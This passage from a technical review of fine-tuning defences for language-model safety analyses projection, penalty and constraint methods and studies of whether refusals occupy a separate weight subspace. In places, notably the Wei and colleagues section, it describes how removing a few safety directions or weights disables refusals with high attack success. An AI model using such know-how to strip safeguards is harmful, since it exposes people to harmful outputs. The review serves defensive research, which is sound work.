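Projecting the rescaled step again restores orthogonality. In the example, (1, −3) becomes (2.08, −1.56), which has a dot product of zero with (3, 4). Ignoring the running average, the step still reduces the task loss to first order, because

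$$\langle g^{u},PDPg^{u}\rangle=(Pg^{u})^{T}D\,(Pg^{u})\ge 0.$$

Here it equals 5.2. This guarantee doesn't hold when projecting only after the rescaling. The pseudocode contains no second projection, so SPF's good results show that the method worked in those experiments but don't test the bound.

### Penalising sensitive directions

A trainer can also make movement along the safety directions expensive instead of forbidding it. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, do this in a method called AlignGuard-LoRA. They use the Fisher information matrix,

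$$F=\mathbb{E}[\nabla L\,\nabla L^{T}],$$

which averages the product of each gradient with itself. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the gradients are typically largest. AlignGuard-LoRA takes the part of the update that lies along the top m of these directions, ΔW_A, and adds the penalty

$$\lambda_A\,\lVert F^{1/2}\Delta W_A\rVert_F^{2}$$

to the task loss. In the paper's two-dimensional example, F has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, so the penalty on an update (Δ₁, Δ₂) is 9Δ₁² + Δ₂². Moving by 0.1 along the first direction costs 0.09, and moving by 0.1 along the second costs 0.01. The task can still use the sensitive direction if the gain is worth the price. Further penalties stabilise the rest of the update and discourage the two parts from overlapping.

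However, L in this formula is the task loss. The leading directions are therefore the ones the new task is most sensitive to, and nothing in the definition connects them to refusals. Penalising updates along them could slow learning of the new task. Das and colleagues support the connection with an experiment in which even small update components along these directions reduced refusals considerably. That could happen if safety and the task depend on the same directions, but that overlap would undermine the idea of separating the two. Computing F from safe responses to harmful requests would be more natural.

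Das and colleagues tested the method on one Llama 3 model with their own benchmark, DriftCheck, which contains 5,000 harmful prompts and 5,000 harmless ones. They report that the method reduced the loss of safety by up to 50% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and that average scores on a set of language tasks stayed within a few points of full fine-tuning. The 50% figure is the best case, so the typical benefit was smaller. Their summary score for safety drift includes changes in toxicity and in refusals of harmful prompts, but not refusals of harmless prompts, which DriftCheck could have measured.

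### Correcting a step only when it would breach a limit

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, published in September, set a limit on damage and let the task do anything that stays within it. They argue that an average is the wrong thing to limit. If the loss on one safety example in 100 rises by 5 and the others don't change, the average rises by only 0.05, although the model may now comply with that one request. They therefore limit the share of examples that get noticeably worse:

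$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\Delta\ell_i>\tau\}\le\alpha.$$

Δℓᵢ is the rise in loss on safety example i compared with the model before fine-tuning, and the term in the sum is 1 if this rise exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, τ was 0.1 and α was 0.05, so the loss could rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the safety examples.

A count has no useful gradient, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace each term with max(1 + β(Δℓᵢ − τ), 0), a ramp that is never smaller than the count. They set β to 10. With these values, 1 + 10(Δℓᵢ − 0.1) equals 10Δℓᵢ, and the constraint becomes

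$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\Delta\ell_i,0)\le 0.005.$$

This still limits an average. It improves on the average they criticise because gains on some examples can't offset losses on others, but it no longer counts failures. A loss increase of 10 on one example in 1,000 would breach the limit, even if the other 999 are fine. The ramp also has the same slope for every example that has got worse, so the correction doesn't concentrate on the worst cases.

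Let g be the left side of the ramp constraint minus α, so that g ≤ 0 means the model is within the limit. The method chooses the step d closest to the ordinary step −∇𝓛 that satisfies ∇g·d ≤ −κg, where κ is a positive constant. The solution is

$$d=-\nabla\mathcal{L}-\lambda\nabla g,\qquad \lambda=\max\!\left(\frac{-\nabla g\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}+\kappa g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^{2}},\,0\right).$$

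With ∇𝓛 = (1, −2) and ∇g = (3, 4), the size of the correction depends on how close the model is to the limit.

| κg | λ | Step d | ∇g·d |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 (well within the limit) | 0 | (−1, 2) | 5 |
| −2 (close to it) | 0.12 | (−1.36, 1.52) | 2 |
| 0 (at the limit) | 0.2 | (−1.6, 1.2) | 0 |
| 5 (beyond it) | 0.4 | (−2.2, 0.4) | −5 |

When the model is exactly at the limit, the correction is an ordinary orthogonal projection. The method tolerates some conflict that SPF would remove while the model is within the limit, and repairs the damage once the model exceeds it. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to the inverse of the learning rate, so that one plain gradient step should bring the model back within the limit. But they also trained with AdamW, whose rescaling breaks that calculation. Estimating g from only 10 safety examples per step adds noise.

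They first tuned each of three models on 5,000 responses labelled as safe and used the result as the reference for Δℓᵢ. They then trained the three models for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. The table gives the share of harmful answers and the accuracy on GSM8K. Results for the fine-tuned versions are averages over three random seeds. SafeGrad is another method that removes conflicts between task and safety gradients.

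| Version | Qwen-3.5-4B | Qwen-3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% / 28.0% | 43.4% / 38.0% | 55.3% / 18.5% |
| Reference model | 35.0% / 17.0% | 54.6% / 25.0% | 78.6% / 17.5% |
| LoRA | 63.7% / 63.3% | 68.1% / 30.0% | 89.4% / 35.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 35.8% / 13.5% | 50.1% / 25.8% | 77.8% / 17.3% |
| AsFT | 34.8% / 13.8% | 52.9% / 23.5% | 79.6% / 20.5% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% / 54.2% | 61.3% / 31.7% | 82.4% / 35.8% |
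| Chance-constrained | 36.0% / 26.7% | 54.8% / 32.5% | 79.4% / 26.8% |

The chance-constrained method kept harmful answers within 1.5 points of the reference model in every case. Safe LoRA and AsFT limited harmful answers about as well, but their accuracy stayed close to the reference model's or fell below it, as one would expect if they mostly shrink the update. SafeGrad improved accuracy more than those two but allowed more harmful answers.

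On Qwen-3.5-4B, the chance-constrained method reached only 26.7% accuracy, compared with LoRA's 63.3%. Even with only 5% harmful data, it reached 39.5% accuracy with 38.6% harmful answers, while SafeGrad reached 62.3% with 41.5%. Many trainers would choose SafeGrad there. The loss of accuracy was much smaller on SST-2, the film-review task. With half the data harmful, the chance-constrained method cut the share of harmful answers from LoRA's 54.6% to 34.0%, and accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%. Each training step took about twice as long as normal.

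The reference models are a weakness of the experiment. The initial safety tuning made Llama and the larger Qwen more harmful than the original models, so Llama kept at its reference level still answered 79.4% of harmful requests harmfully.

Entesari and Fazlyab also started from safer reference models trained with a defence called Antibody. The method preserved the safety of these models less well. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, harmful answers rose from 20.4% to 34.7% for Qwen-3.5-4B and from 42.6% to 54.3% for Llama. The researchers suggest that the loss on fixed safe responses does not capture all of the added safety, and that these models may need a smaller τ. A model can keep assigning nearly the same probability to a list of recorded refusals while becoming more likely to answer other harmful requests.

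## Is there a safety subspace separate from the directions that tasks need?

All the methods described so far assume that a trainer can protect the directions that matter for safety and still leave enough others for learning the task. If refusals and the task depend on the same directions, a projection can protect refusals only by blocking part of the learning. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on five models and concluded that safety does not occupy a linear subspace of its own. Several other studies seem to show the opposite, but most measure something different.

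### Alignment directions against random ones

The five models were Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B, and Qwen-2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of each aligned model for one pass on three datasets. The first had 20,000 problems from MetaMathQA, a collection of reworded mathematics questions. The second had 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, a public set of questions and answers with safety labels. The third was a contaminated mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples.

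They then subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's, ran SVD on the difference for each weight matrix, and put its top k output directions into the columns of a matrix U_k. This gives a genuine projector, which splits an update into two parts:

$$\Delta W = P_k\,\Delta W + (I-P_k)\,\Delta W,\qquad P_k = U_kU_k^{T}.$$

They added one part back to the aligned model, discarded the other, and measured accuracy on GSM8K and the harmfulness score on AdvBench.

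Any projection shrinks an update, and shrinking alone moves a model back towards its safe starting point. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore repeated every test with random subspaces of the same dimension, a control that the Safe LoRA experiments lacked. They used two kinds of random subspace, one built from k randomly chosen singular vectors of the alignment direction and the other from a random matrix. If the top alignment directions are specially connected to safety, projecting onto them should affect harmful and useful updates differently from projecting onto random ones.

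They first measured how much of each update's squared length lay in the subspace. The share grew in proportion to k, so a quarter of the directions held about a quarter of the squared length. It was about the same for alignment and random subspaces, and for harmful and useful updates. Harmful updates are therefore about as large along alignment directions as along random ones, contrary to the reasoning behind Safe LoRA. Because updates are spread so evenly, AsFT's penalty acts much like weight decay unless its subspace is large.

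However, parts of equal length had different effects on behaviour. The table shows the results when the update kept half of the directions. The accuracy columns are for models trained on mathematics, and the harmfulness columns are for models trained on harmful data. Each random column gives results for both kinds of random subspace.

| Model | Accuracy before → after | Top half | Random halves | Harmfulness before → after | Top half | Random halves |
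|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 25% | 23%, 22% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37, 3.34 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 55% | 53%, 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78, 1.74 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 65% | 64%, 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62, 1.66 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20% → 30% | 26% | 25%, 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09, 2.15 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 76% | 74%, 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53, 1.48 |

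For every model, the top alignment directions preserved more of the mathematical ability and more of the harmfulness than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is simply sensitive to these directions, so changes along them have large effects whatever the training data. A defence that keeps updates inside the alignment subspace would therefore leave a model trained on harmful data more harmful than a random projection of the same size would.

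They also say that the directions amplify both kinds of learning equally, but their results don't quite fit that. On Llama-2 7B, the top half of the directions kept 60% of the accuracy gain, compared with 50% for the random halves, and 52% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 21% to 25%. Qwen-2.5 1.5B shows a similar but smaller gap. Accuracy is hard to compare with a 1 to 5 harmfulness rating, and a difference of one percentage point in accuracy is close to rounding error. Still, the alignment directions may matter somewhat more for harmful learning than for mathematics.

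### Removing the alignment directions

If safety has a separate subspace, removing its directions from a contaminated update should reduce harm more than it reduces accuracy. Ponkshe and colleagues found that accuracy and harmfulness fell together as they removed more of the top alignment directions. Removing these directions was worse than removing random ones, because it reduced accuracy faster and harmfulness at about the same rate.

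The paper plots these results, but its tables for the contaminated data seem to describe the opposite operation, in which the update keeps only the chosen directions. The captions describe it this way, and the scores rise with the number of directions. The tables are consistent with the plots. Contaminated training raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5 3B from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99. Keeping the top half of the directions gave 65% accuracy and 1.69 harmfulness, while keeping random halves gave 64% accuracy and harmfulness between 1.57 and 1.62.

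Small differences in these results are hard to trust. Keeping a random 99% of the directions should change almost nothing, but it cut the harmfulness of Qwen-2.5 7B from 2.12 to between 1.75 and 1.84, which undid at least a third of the rise from harmful training. The models used a 16-bit number format, so perhaps many small changes were lost to rounding when the researchers added the projected update back to the weights. For Llama-2 7B, the random controls have identical scores for the harmful and contaminated updates at three of the five subspace sizes, which is unlikely for two different updates.

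The overall pattern held in several checks. In ten separate tests on Qwen-2.5 1.5B, projecting single layers did not separate safety from learning at any layer. MMLU accuracy stayed within about a point across the projections of the two smaller Qwen models, so general damage to the models can't explain the results. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed between 3% and 6%.

An alignment direction captures more than safety, so Ponkshe and colleagues also fine-tuned base models on only the BeaverTails answers labelled safe, and defined the subspace from the resulting weight change. The pattern was the same, but these models were not very safe. The safety-tuned Llama-2 7B had a harmfulness score of 3.54, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's chat version. Its weight change probably contains little of what makes the chat version refuse harmful requests. A further test with direct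 preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, gave similar results for Llama-3.2 1B.

### Measuring how much two subspaces overlap

A safety subspace might lie outside the top alignment directions, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates with one another. They reasoned that if such a subspace exists, alignment and harmful fine-tuning should both use it, because they change safety in opposite ways.

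For each of two updates, they took the fewest output directions that account for a chosen share of its squared length. If the columns of Q_V and Q_W hold those directions, and k_V and k_W are their numbers, the overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_V^{T}Q_W\rVert_F^{2}}{\min(k_V,k_W)}.$$

Like the overlap score in the SPF measurements, it runs from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 1 when one contains the other. A random subspace with k of the d dimensions captures k/d of a vector's squared length on average, so the overlap expected by chance is max(k_V, k_W)/d.

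Suppose one subspace is the line through (1, 0, 0) and the other is the plane spanned by (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The dot products are 0.6 and 0, so the overlap is 0.36, which is less than the 2/3 expected by chance. In large models too, when the chosen share is high, each subspace contains most of the available directions, so a large overlap means little unless it exceeds the chance level.

Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance would predict. The useful and harmful updates overlapped most, and the alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. In the models the researchers safety-tuned themselves, the useful update was closest to the safety update. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning relies on a general learning subspace rather than one specific to safety.

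The comparison is confounded because the useful and harmful updates start from the same aligned weights and use the same optimiser settings, while a company produced the alignment update from different weights with far more data. We should therefore expect the useful and harmful updates to be somewhat similar even if a safety subspace exists. But this doesn't explain why the useful update was closest to the safety update in the other models.

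The measure is also insensitive to small shared subspaces. Suppose two updates each use 400 of 4,096 output directions, share exactly four, and otherwise overlap by chance. Their overlap is about 0.106, compared with 0.098 for two unrelated subspaces. This difference would be easy to miss, but four directions might be enough to control whether the model refuses.

The overlap measure also can't show whether one update undoes another, because it compares only the directions they use, not which way they push along them. Ponkshe and colleagues reversed the sign of the alignment update so that it would resemble a harmful one, but this leaves the subspace, and so the overlap, unchanged.

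### Do harmful prompts have activations of their own?

Safety might still have its own directions in the model's activations. To test this, Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets through the models. The harmless prompts were competition mathematics problems, and the harmful ones came from BeaverTails and from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, many of them toxic. At each layer, they recorded the activation of the last token the model generated and computed the overlap between the datasets' activations.

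Mathematics and harmful prompts overlapped more than chance would predict, and the two harmful datasets were sometimes no more similar to each other than to mathematics. The finding held for earlier tokens and when harmless prompts from a refusal dataset replaced the mathematics prompts.

Much of this overlap may have little to do with safety. Activations for any English text share some components, and the measure gives priority to the largest components. A hateful statement and a request for help with a crime may also have less in common than one would expect from their shared label. A small component could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without raising the overlap between the harmful datasets.

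Ponkshe and colleagues accept that models have components that control refusal. They cite earlier work that found a single direction in a model's activations whose removal stops the model from refusing. But they argue that these directions give local control over a particular model on particular prompts, and that nobody has shown them to form a stable subspace that encodes only safety. A defence against fine-tuning needs a stable subspace because it must still work after the weights have changed.

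### Safety directions after subtracting useful ones

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the parts of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat that matter for safety and for nothing else. They ran the models on refusals of harmful requests and on answers to ordinary instructions, and applied SVD to each layer's outputs to find the leading safety and utility directions. Let Πˢ and Πᵘ be the projectors onto them. They then removed this part of the weights:

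$$(I-\Pi^{u})\,\Pi^{s}\,W.$$

The factor I − Πᵘ limits the change to outputs orthogonal to the utility directions. Suppose W is the identity matrix, the utility direction is (1, 0) and the safety direction is (0.8, 0.6). The new weights are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}.$$

The input (0.8, 0.6) used to produce the output (0.8, 0.6). It now produces (0.8, 0), which keeps only the component that the input shares with utility.

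Without the subtraction, Wei and colleagues got a result much like that of Ponkshe and colleagues. Removing just the top safety direction of 4,096 in each matrix cut average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests from 58% to 38%, when guessing would score 37.5%. It is unsurprising that a model that had lost nearly all of its measured ability also stopped refusing, especially since any response without a refusal phrase counted as a successful attack.

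With the subtraction, the two abilities did separate. Removing the top 6 safety directions while protecting the top 96 utility directions kept the 7B model's accuracy at 58%, but raised its attack success rate from about zero to 71% on plain requests, and to 97% when an attacker added an optimised string of text. A similar method for individual weights made nearly every attack succeed by deleting less than 3% of them, with accuracy still above 50%.

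This counts against Ponkshe and colleagues' broader conclusion that no linear subspace isolates safety. Removing the right few directions can disable most refusals with little loss of other abilities, at least in Llama-2 and on multiple-choice tests. It doesn't contradict their projection experiments, because they never subtracted the useful directions from their alignment subspace.

Deleting a component shows that refusals depend on it. A defence also needs refusals to survive fine-tuning when that component is preserved, and they might not. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the most safety-relevant weights while fine-tuning on examples from Alpaca.

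| Share of weights frozen | ASR after 10 examples | ASR after 50 | ASR after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples removed most of the protection even with two-thirds of the weights frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. Freezing weights does not stop their inputs from changing or other weights from counteracting them. Kim and colleagues later got substantial protection on the same model by freezing 10% of the original weights, but they chose the weights by a different rule and trained on mathematics. How well freezing works may therefore depend heavily on the selection rule and the training data.

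Wei and colleagues' evidence supports the existence of a compact set of safety directions. They did not try freezing directions, so their evidence does not support the claim that protecting this set keeps a model safe.

### How orthogonal is safety training with LoRA?

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained LoRA adapters to refuse harmful requests and found that the models became much safer with little effect on other abilities. On one set of jailbreak prompts, ASR for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 40.1% to 7.8%, while accuracy on competition mathematics fell only from 71.2% to 70.2%. Training all the weights on the same data cut ASR to 0.05% but lowered mathematics accuracy to 60.4%. The gap between the two methods was wider for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose MMLU score fell from 54.5% to 53.5% with LoRA and to 9.3% with full training. LoRA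 had a larger effect on Mistral-7B, lowering its MMLU score by about 3.5 points.

Their explanation is that LoRA puts safety into a subspace nearly orthogonal to the one that carries the model's existing abilities. They compared the top eight input directions of the safety update with the top eight of the original weights by computing the dot product of every pair. The largest dot product was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full training.

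A value below 0.1 does mean that the two sets of directions are almost orthogonal. If none of the 64 dot products exceeds 0.1, the overlap measure can't exceed 64 × 0.01/8 = 0.08. But two random sets of eight directions would also be almost orthogonal in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B has 224 weight matrices of the relevant kinds, and for random directions the largest dot product across all of them would be about 0.06. LoRA's safety updates may therefore lie in a special subspace, or they may just be close to random with respect to those eight directions.

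The original weights also have thousands of input directions beyond the top eight, and a task may depend on any of them. To test whether safety is separate from mathematics, one would compare the safety update with an update from mathematics training, or with the inputs that mathematics problems produce. Mou and colleagues trained adapters on finance and code for comparison. Both overlapped more with the original weights than the safety adapter did, and both damaged general abilities more. This suggests that safety training interferes less with general abilities than some other kinds of training do, but it doesn't show whether later finance training would interfere with safety.

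Their measurements of activations are more relevant to the question. LoRA safety training changed the last token's activations less than full training did on harmless instructions, but more on jailbreak prompts. An update can evidently act selectively on harmful requests, even though the activations of harmful and harmless prompts overlap in their largest components.

### Running the projection in reverse

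Two methods keep safety training out of the directions that general abilities need, instead of keeping task training out of the safety directions. If a model could learn to refuse only through the directions that tasks use, these methods would block safety training.

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the null-space condition to reinforcement learning in a method called NSPO. The method estimates the null space from 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code, with an eigenvalue cut-off of 0.0005, and projects each safety gradient onto it. A safety classifier supplies the reward. NSPO omits the usual penalty for departing from the original model, because the penalty pulls training back towards that less safe model.

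| Model | Version | HarmBench ASR | SORRY-Bench ASR | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Before safety training | 7.5% | 34.2% | 75.4% | 96.2% |
| | NSPO | 0.2% | 16.8% | 76.4% | 93.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Before safety training | 13.8% | 41.9% | 81.7% | 94.4% |
| | NSPO | 0.5% | 19.5% | 82.0% | 94.3% |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench contain harmful requests, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. Safety improved considerably while the other scores barely changed, except for a three-point drop in Llama's AlpacaEval score. So a model can learn to refuse more reliably mostly through directions that general tasks hardly use. However, none of the seven capability benchmarks tests over-refusal, and both models already refused most of the harmful requests before training.

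The separation wasn't complete. When Niu and colleagues raised the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, general abilities held up better but safety got worse. A stricter eigenvalue cut-off had the same effect. Both changes leave fewer directions for safety training to use. If safety training needed none of the directions that general tasks use, neither change should have weakened it.

The other method, OGPSA, comes from *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. It computes one gradient on examples of helpful answers and another on examples of truthful ones, and removes both directions from each safety gradient. In the main DPO experiments, 200 examples per direction were enough. The table compares ordinary safety training (supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO) with the same training under OGPSA. Higher scores are better in every column. StrongREJECT tests resistance to harmful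 requests, and SimpleQA asks short factual questions.

| Model | Version | StrongREJECT | IFEval | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Before safety training | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 |
| | Ordinary | 95.5 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 72.1 |
| | OGPSA | 97.1 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Before safety training | 56.6 | 67.3 | 1.9 | 71.1 |
| | Ordinary | 99.9 | 43.3 | 0.3 | 69.0 |
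| | OGPSA | 94.5 | 57.7 | 3.3 | 70.0 |

OGPSA removes only two directions from a gradient with billions of entries. Removing two random directions would barely change the gradient, so the large improvement on IFEval suggests that much of the conflict between safety and instruction-following lies in very few directions at any one time. Qwen kept all of its safety gains on StrongREJECT, but Llama lost some. On another safety test, built from real user conversations, Llama scored 45.8 with OGPSA, compared with 59.4 with ordinary training. Apparently, some of what Llama would have learned about safety lay along the two removed directions.

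Those directions also change during training. In a DPO experiment on Qwen, recomputing them every five steps gave a SimpleQA score of 3.35, while computing them once at the start gave 1.50, about the same as using no projection. MMLU was slightly higher with the fixed directions, so not every ability depends on recomputing them. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* therefore claims only that each step preserves the chosen abilities to first order.

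Both methods show that safety training can succeed when it is constrained to avoid the directions that general abilities use most, but not that ordinary safety training avoids those directions. Someone who fine-tunes a published model has to protect refusals wherever the developer's training left them, and the developer probably used no such constraint.

### Few directions are not necessarily separate ones

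The concentrated safety gradients behind SPF don't necessarily contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, because a task can use the same few directions that safety does. Suppose the safety gradient lies entirely along (1, 0, 0), the most concentrated case possible, and the task gradient is (3, 1, 1). Most of the task's learning signal then lies in the one-dimensional safety subspace, and removing that direction deletes 9 of the task gradient's squared length of 11.

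SPF barely lowered task scores, but this doesn't prove that the task gradients avoided the safety directions. SPF projects during training, so the optimiser may have found a solution that didn't need the blocked directions. Ponkshe and colleagues projected finished updates, so the optimiser couldn't adapt to the projection. Fine-tuning can therefore use the safety directions when they are available and still learn the task when they are blocked.

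The studies also describe different objects, and safety can be concentrated in one and spread out in another. A weight difference is the sum of all the updates in a training run, a gradient describes the effect of the next small step, and activations are what a layer receives or produces on particular inputs. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the output directions of weight changes, whereas Mou and colleagues compared input directions. Two matrices can overlap in their output directions but not in their input directions, or the reverse.

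### Which defences does the negative result reach?

The doubt about a separate safety subspace applies most directly to Safe LoRA, because Ponkshe and colleagues found that the part of an update inside the alignment subspace does more harm than a random part of equal size. Their controls also support the view that Safe LoRA works mainly by shrinking updates. On Llama-2 7B, keeping a random half of the directions, with no safety information, undid more than three-quarters of the rise in harmfulness on average. The same doubt applies to CSULoRA because it also treats the leading alignment directions specially, although it combines input and output projections and the experiments tested only output projections.

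For AsFT, the results weaken the rationale without testing how a model would adapt to the penalty during training.

Ponkshe and colleagues name SaLoRA as another method that depends on a separate safety subspace. SaLoRA takes its directions from a layer's outputs on harmful prompts, so their activation test is relevant, but they did not run SaLoRA's projection. Overlapping activations would mean that SaLoRA blocks some changes the task needs, though it could still protect refusals.

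GuardSpace assumes even less, only that enough of each task input lies outside the directions that the calibration prompts use. Overlap could make the task harder to learn but doesn't affect the guarantee for the calibration prompts. SPF and SafeAnchor use safety gradients, which Ponkshe and colleagues did not examine.

The most useful test of these methods would be to run the same random-direction control during training. If SPF kept a model as safe with ten random directions per matrix as with ten safety directions, the choice of subspace would not explain its success. If only the safety directions worked, refusals would depend on something in them, even if the task sometimes depends on them too.

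## Does the protection last through long and repeated training?

A projection relies on directions estimated at one set of weights. Fine-tuning moves the weights, sometimes over many epochs or several tasks in a row, and by the end different directions may matter for safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that this makes existing projection defences fundamentally insufficient.

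### How curvature can bend training towards unsafe weights

Harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals. This is surprising if safety depends on only a few directions among billions, because an update for an unrelated task should have almost no component along them. A random update puts about d/n of its squared length into any d of n dimensions, which is about 1.4 billionths for 10 directions in a model with 7 billion weights.

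Springer and colleagues think this happens because the task gradient changes direction during training. They measure safety by the log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses. When the weights change by a small amount Δθ, the safety loss is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{T}F\,\Delta\theta,$$

where F is the Fisher information matrix for safety examples, computed at the aligned weights. A step along an eigenvector of F with a large eigenvalue does the most damage. Let P be the projector onto the top d eigenvectors, g the task gradient at the start, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss, which describes its curvature. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

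- Safety is concentrated in a few directions. The top d eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to at most ε.
- The task gradient starts almost orthogonal to those directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- The curvature of the task loss pushes training into them, so ‖F^{1/2}PHg‖ ≥ γ.

For gradient descent with very small steps, the weights after time t (roughly the learning rate times the number of steps) have moved by

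$$\theta(t)-\theta(0) = -t\,g+\frac{t^{2}}{2}Hg+O(t^{3}).$$

The first term has almost no component along the sensitive directions, but the second has a significant one. Movement along these directions, weighted by F^{1/2}, is therefore at least γt²/2 − εt − O(t³), up to a constant factor on ε. The safety loss depends on the square of this movement, so it grows like t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

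For example, let x be a direction the task uses and y a sensitive one, and let the task loss be −x − 0.2xy. At the origin, the gradient has no y component. Once x is positive, raising y also lowers the task loss, so training starts to move along y. If gradient descent starts at the origin, y is about 0.1 at time t = 1 and about 0.4 at t = 2. If the safety loss is 5y², it rises from about 0.05 to 0.8 between those times.

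The result assumes that the aligned model already gives the ideal distribution of responses, although an appendix replaces this with a weaker local condition. It also assumes smooth losses and plain gradient descent, without batch noise or Adam. Most importantly for long training, it holds only for small t, so it describes how damage begins but doesn't predict a model's state after 20 epochs.

The proof of the t⁴ law also has a gap. It subtracts an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t, so the lower bound can be negative in the range where it is supposed to apply. When ε is zero, the t³ term has to vanish because the safety loss can't fall below its minimum, so a more careful proof may be possible.

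### What the experiments test

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. Two contained bad advice that was not openly harmful, and one contained the 100 Alpaca examples that an earlier study had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the models' answers to the 520 AdvBench requests on a scale of 1 to 5.

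| Training data | Llama, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.10 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 2.15 |
| Alpaca, 100 random | 1.31 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 2.92 |
| GSM8K, 100 random | 1.10 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 3.42 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected | 1.18 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 3.68 |
| Risky financial advice | 4.71 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 3.78 |
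| Bad medical advice | 2.46 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 3.86 |
| PureBad | 4.89 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 3.98 |

The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama stayed at its original level after LoRA training on summaries or GSM8K.

They also computed an overlap score for each finished update, which is the quadratic form above without the factor of one half, applied to randomly compressed weights. When they trained all the weights, the bad-advice datasets scored similarly to PureBad and the harmless datasets scored much lower, but the score didn't clearly separate the selected Alpaca examples from the harmless data. With LoRA, the score didn't clearly track harmfulness, which is a serious limitation here because most projection methods use LoRA.

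These experiments test whether updates that overlap with sensitive directions do more harm, but not how the updates came to overlap. Springer and colleagues did not measure γ, which they consider would take too much computation, or check whether the movement grows like t² or the loss like t⁴. Their evidence that safety is concentrated is also weaker than it looks. They estimated F from 100 examples in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so at most 100 of its eigenvalues could be above zero, whatever the examples were about. The sharp decline within those 100 is more informative, but it needs to be compared with the results for harmless text.

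### Does the argument apply to an enforced projection?

The theorem describes ordinary training that happens to start orthogonal to the sensitive directions. A defence such as SafeAnchor instead removes the sensitive component at every step. If P stays fixed and each step is −η(I − P)g_k, the total movement along the protected directions after T steps is

$$P(\theta_T-\theta_0) = -\eta\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}P(I-P)\,g_k = 0,$$

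because P(I − P) = 0. The curvature of the task loss makes no difference. In the example above, training would move along x indefinitely while y stayed at zero.

The paper's abstract nevertheless describes null-space projections as addressing only "the initial snapshot of a fundamentally dynamic problem". For a fixed subspace, this is true only of methods that start out orthogonal but don't stay that way, including those whose optimiser undoes the projection. GuardSpace's special starting values, for example, gave little protection without the projector.

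A fixed projection can also fail because the sensitive directions may change as the weights move. Suppose the safe weights lie along the curve y = 0.1x² and the safety loss is 5(y − 0.1x²)². At the origin, y is the sensitive direction, so a fixed projector holds y at zero. As the weights move along the x-axis, the curve bends away from it, and the safety loss rises to 0.05 at x = 1 and 0.8 at x = 2. This is the same t⁴ growth as before, but here it comes from the shape of the safety loss.

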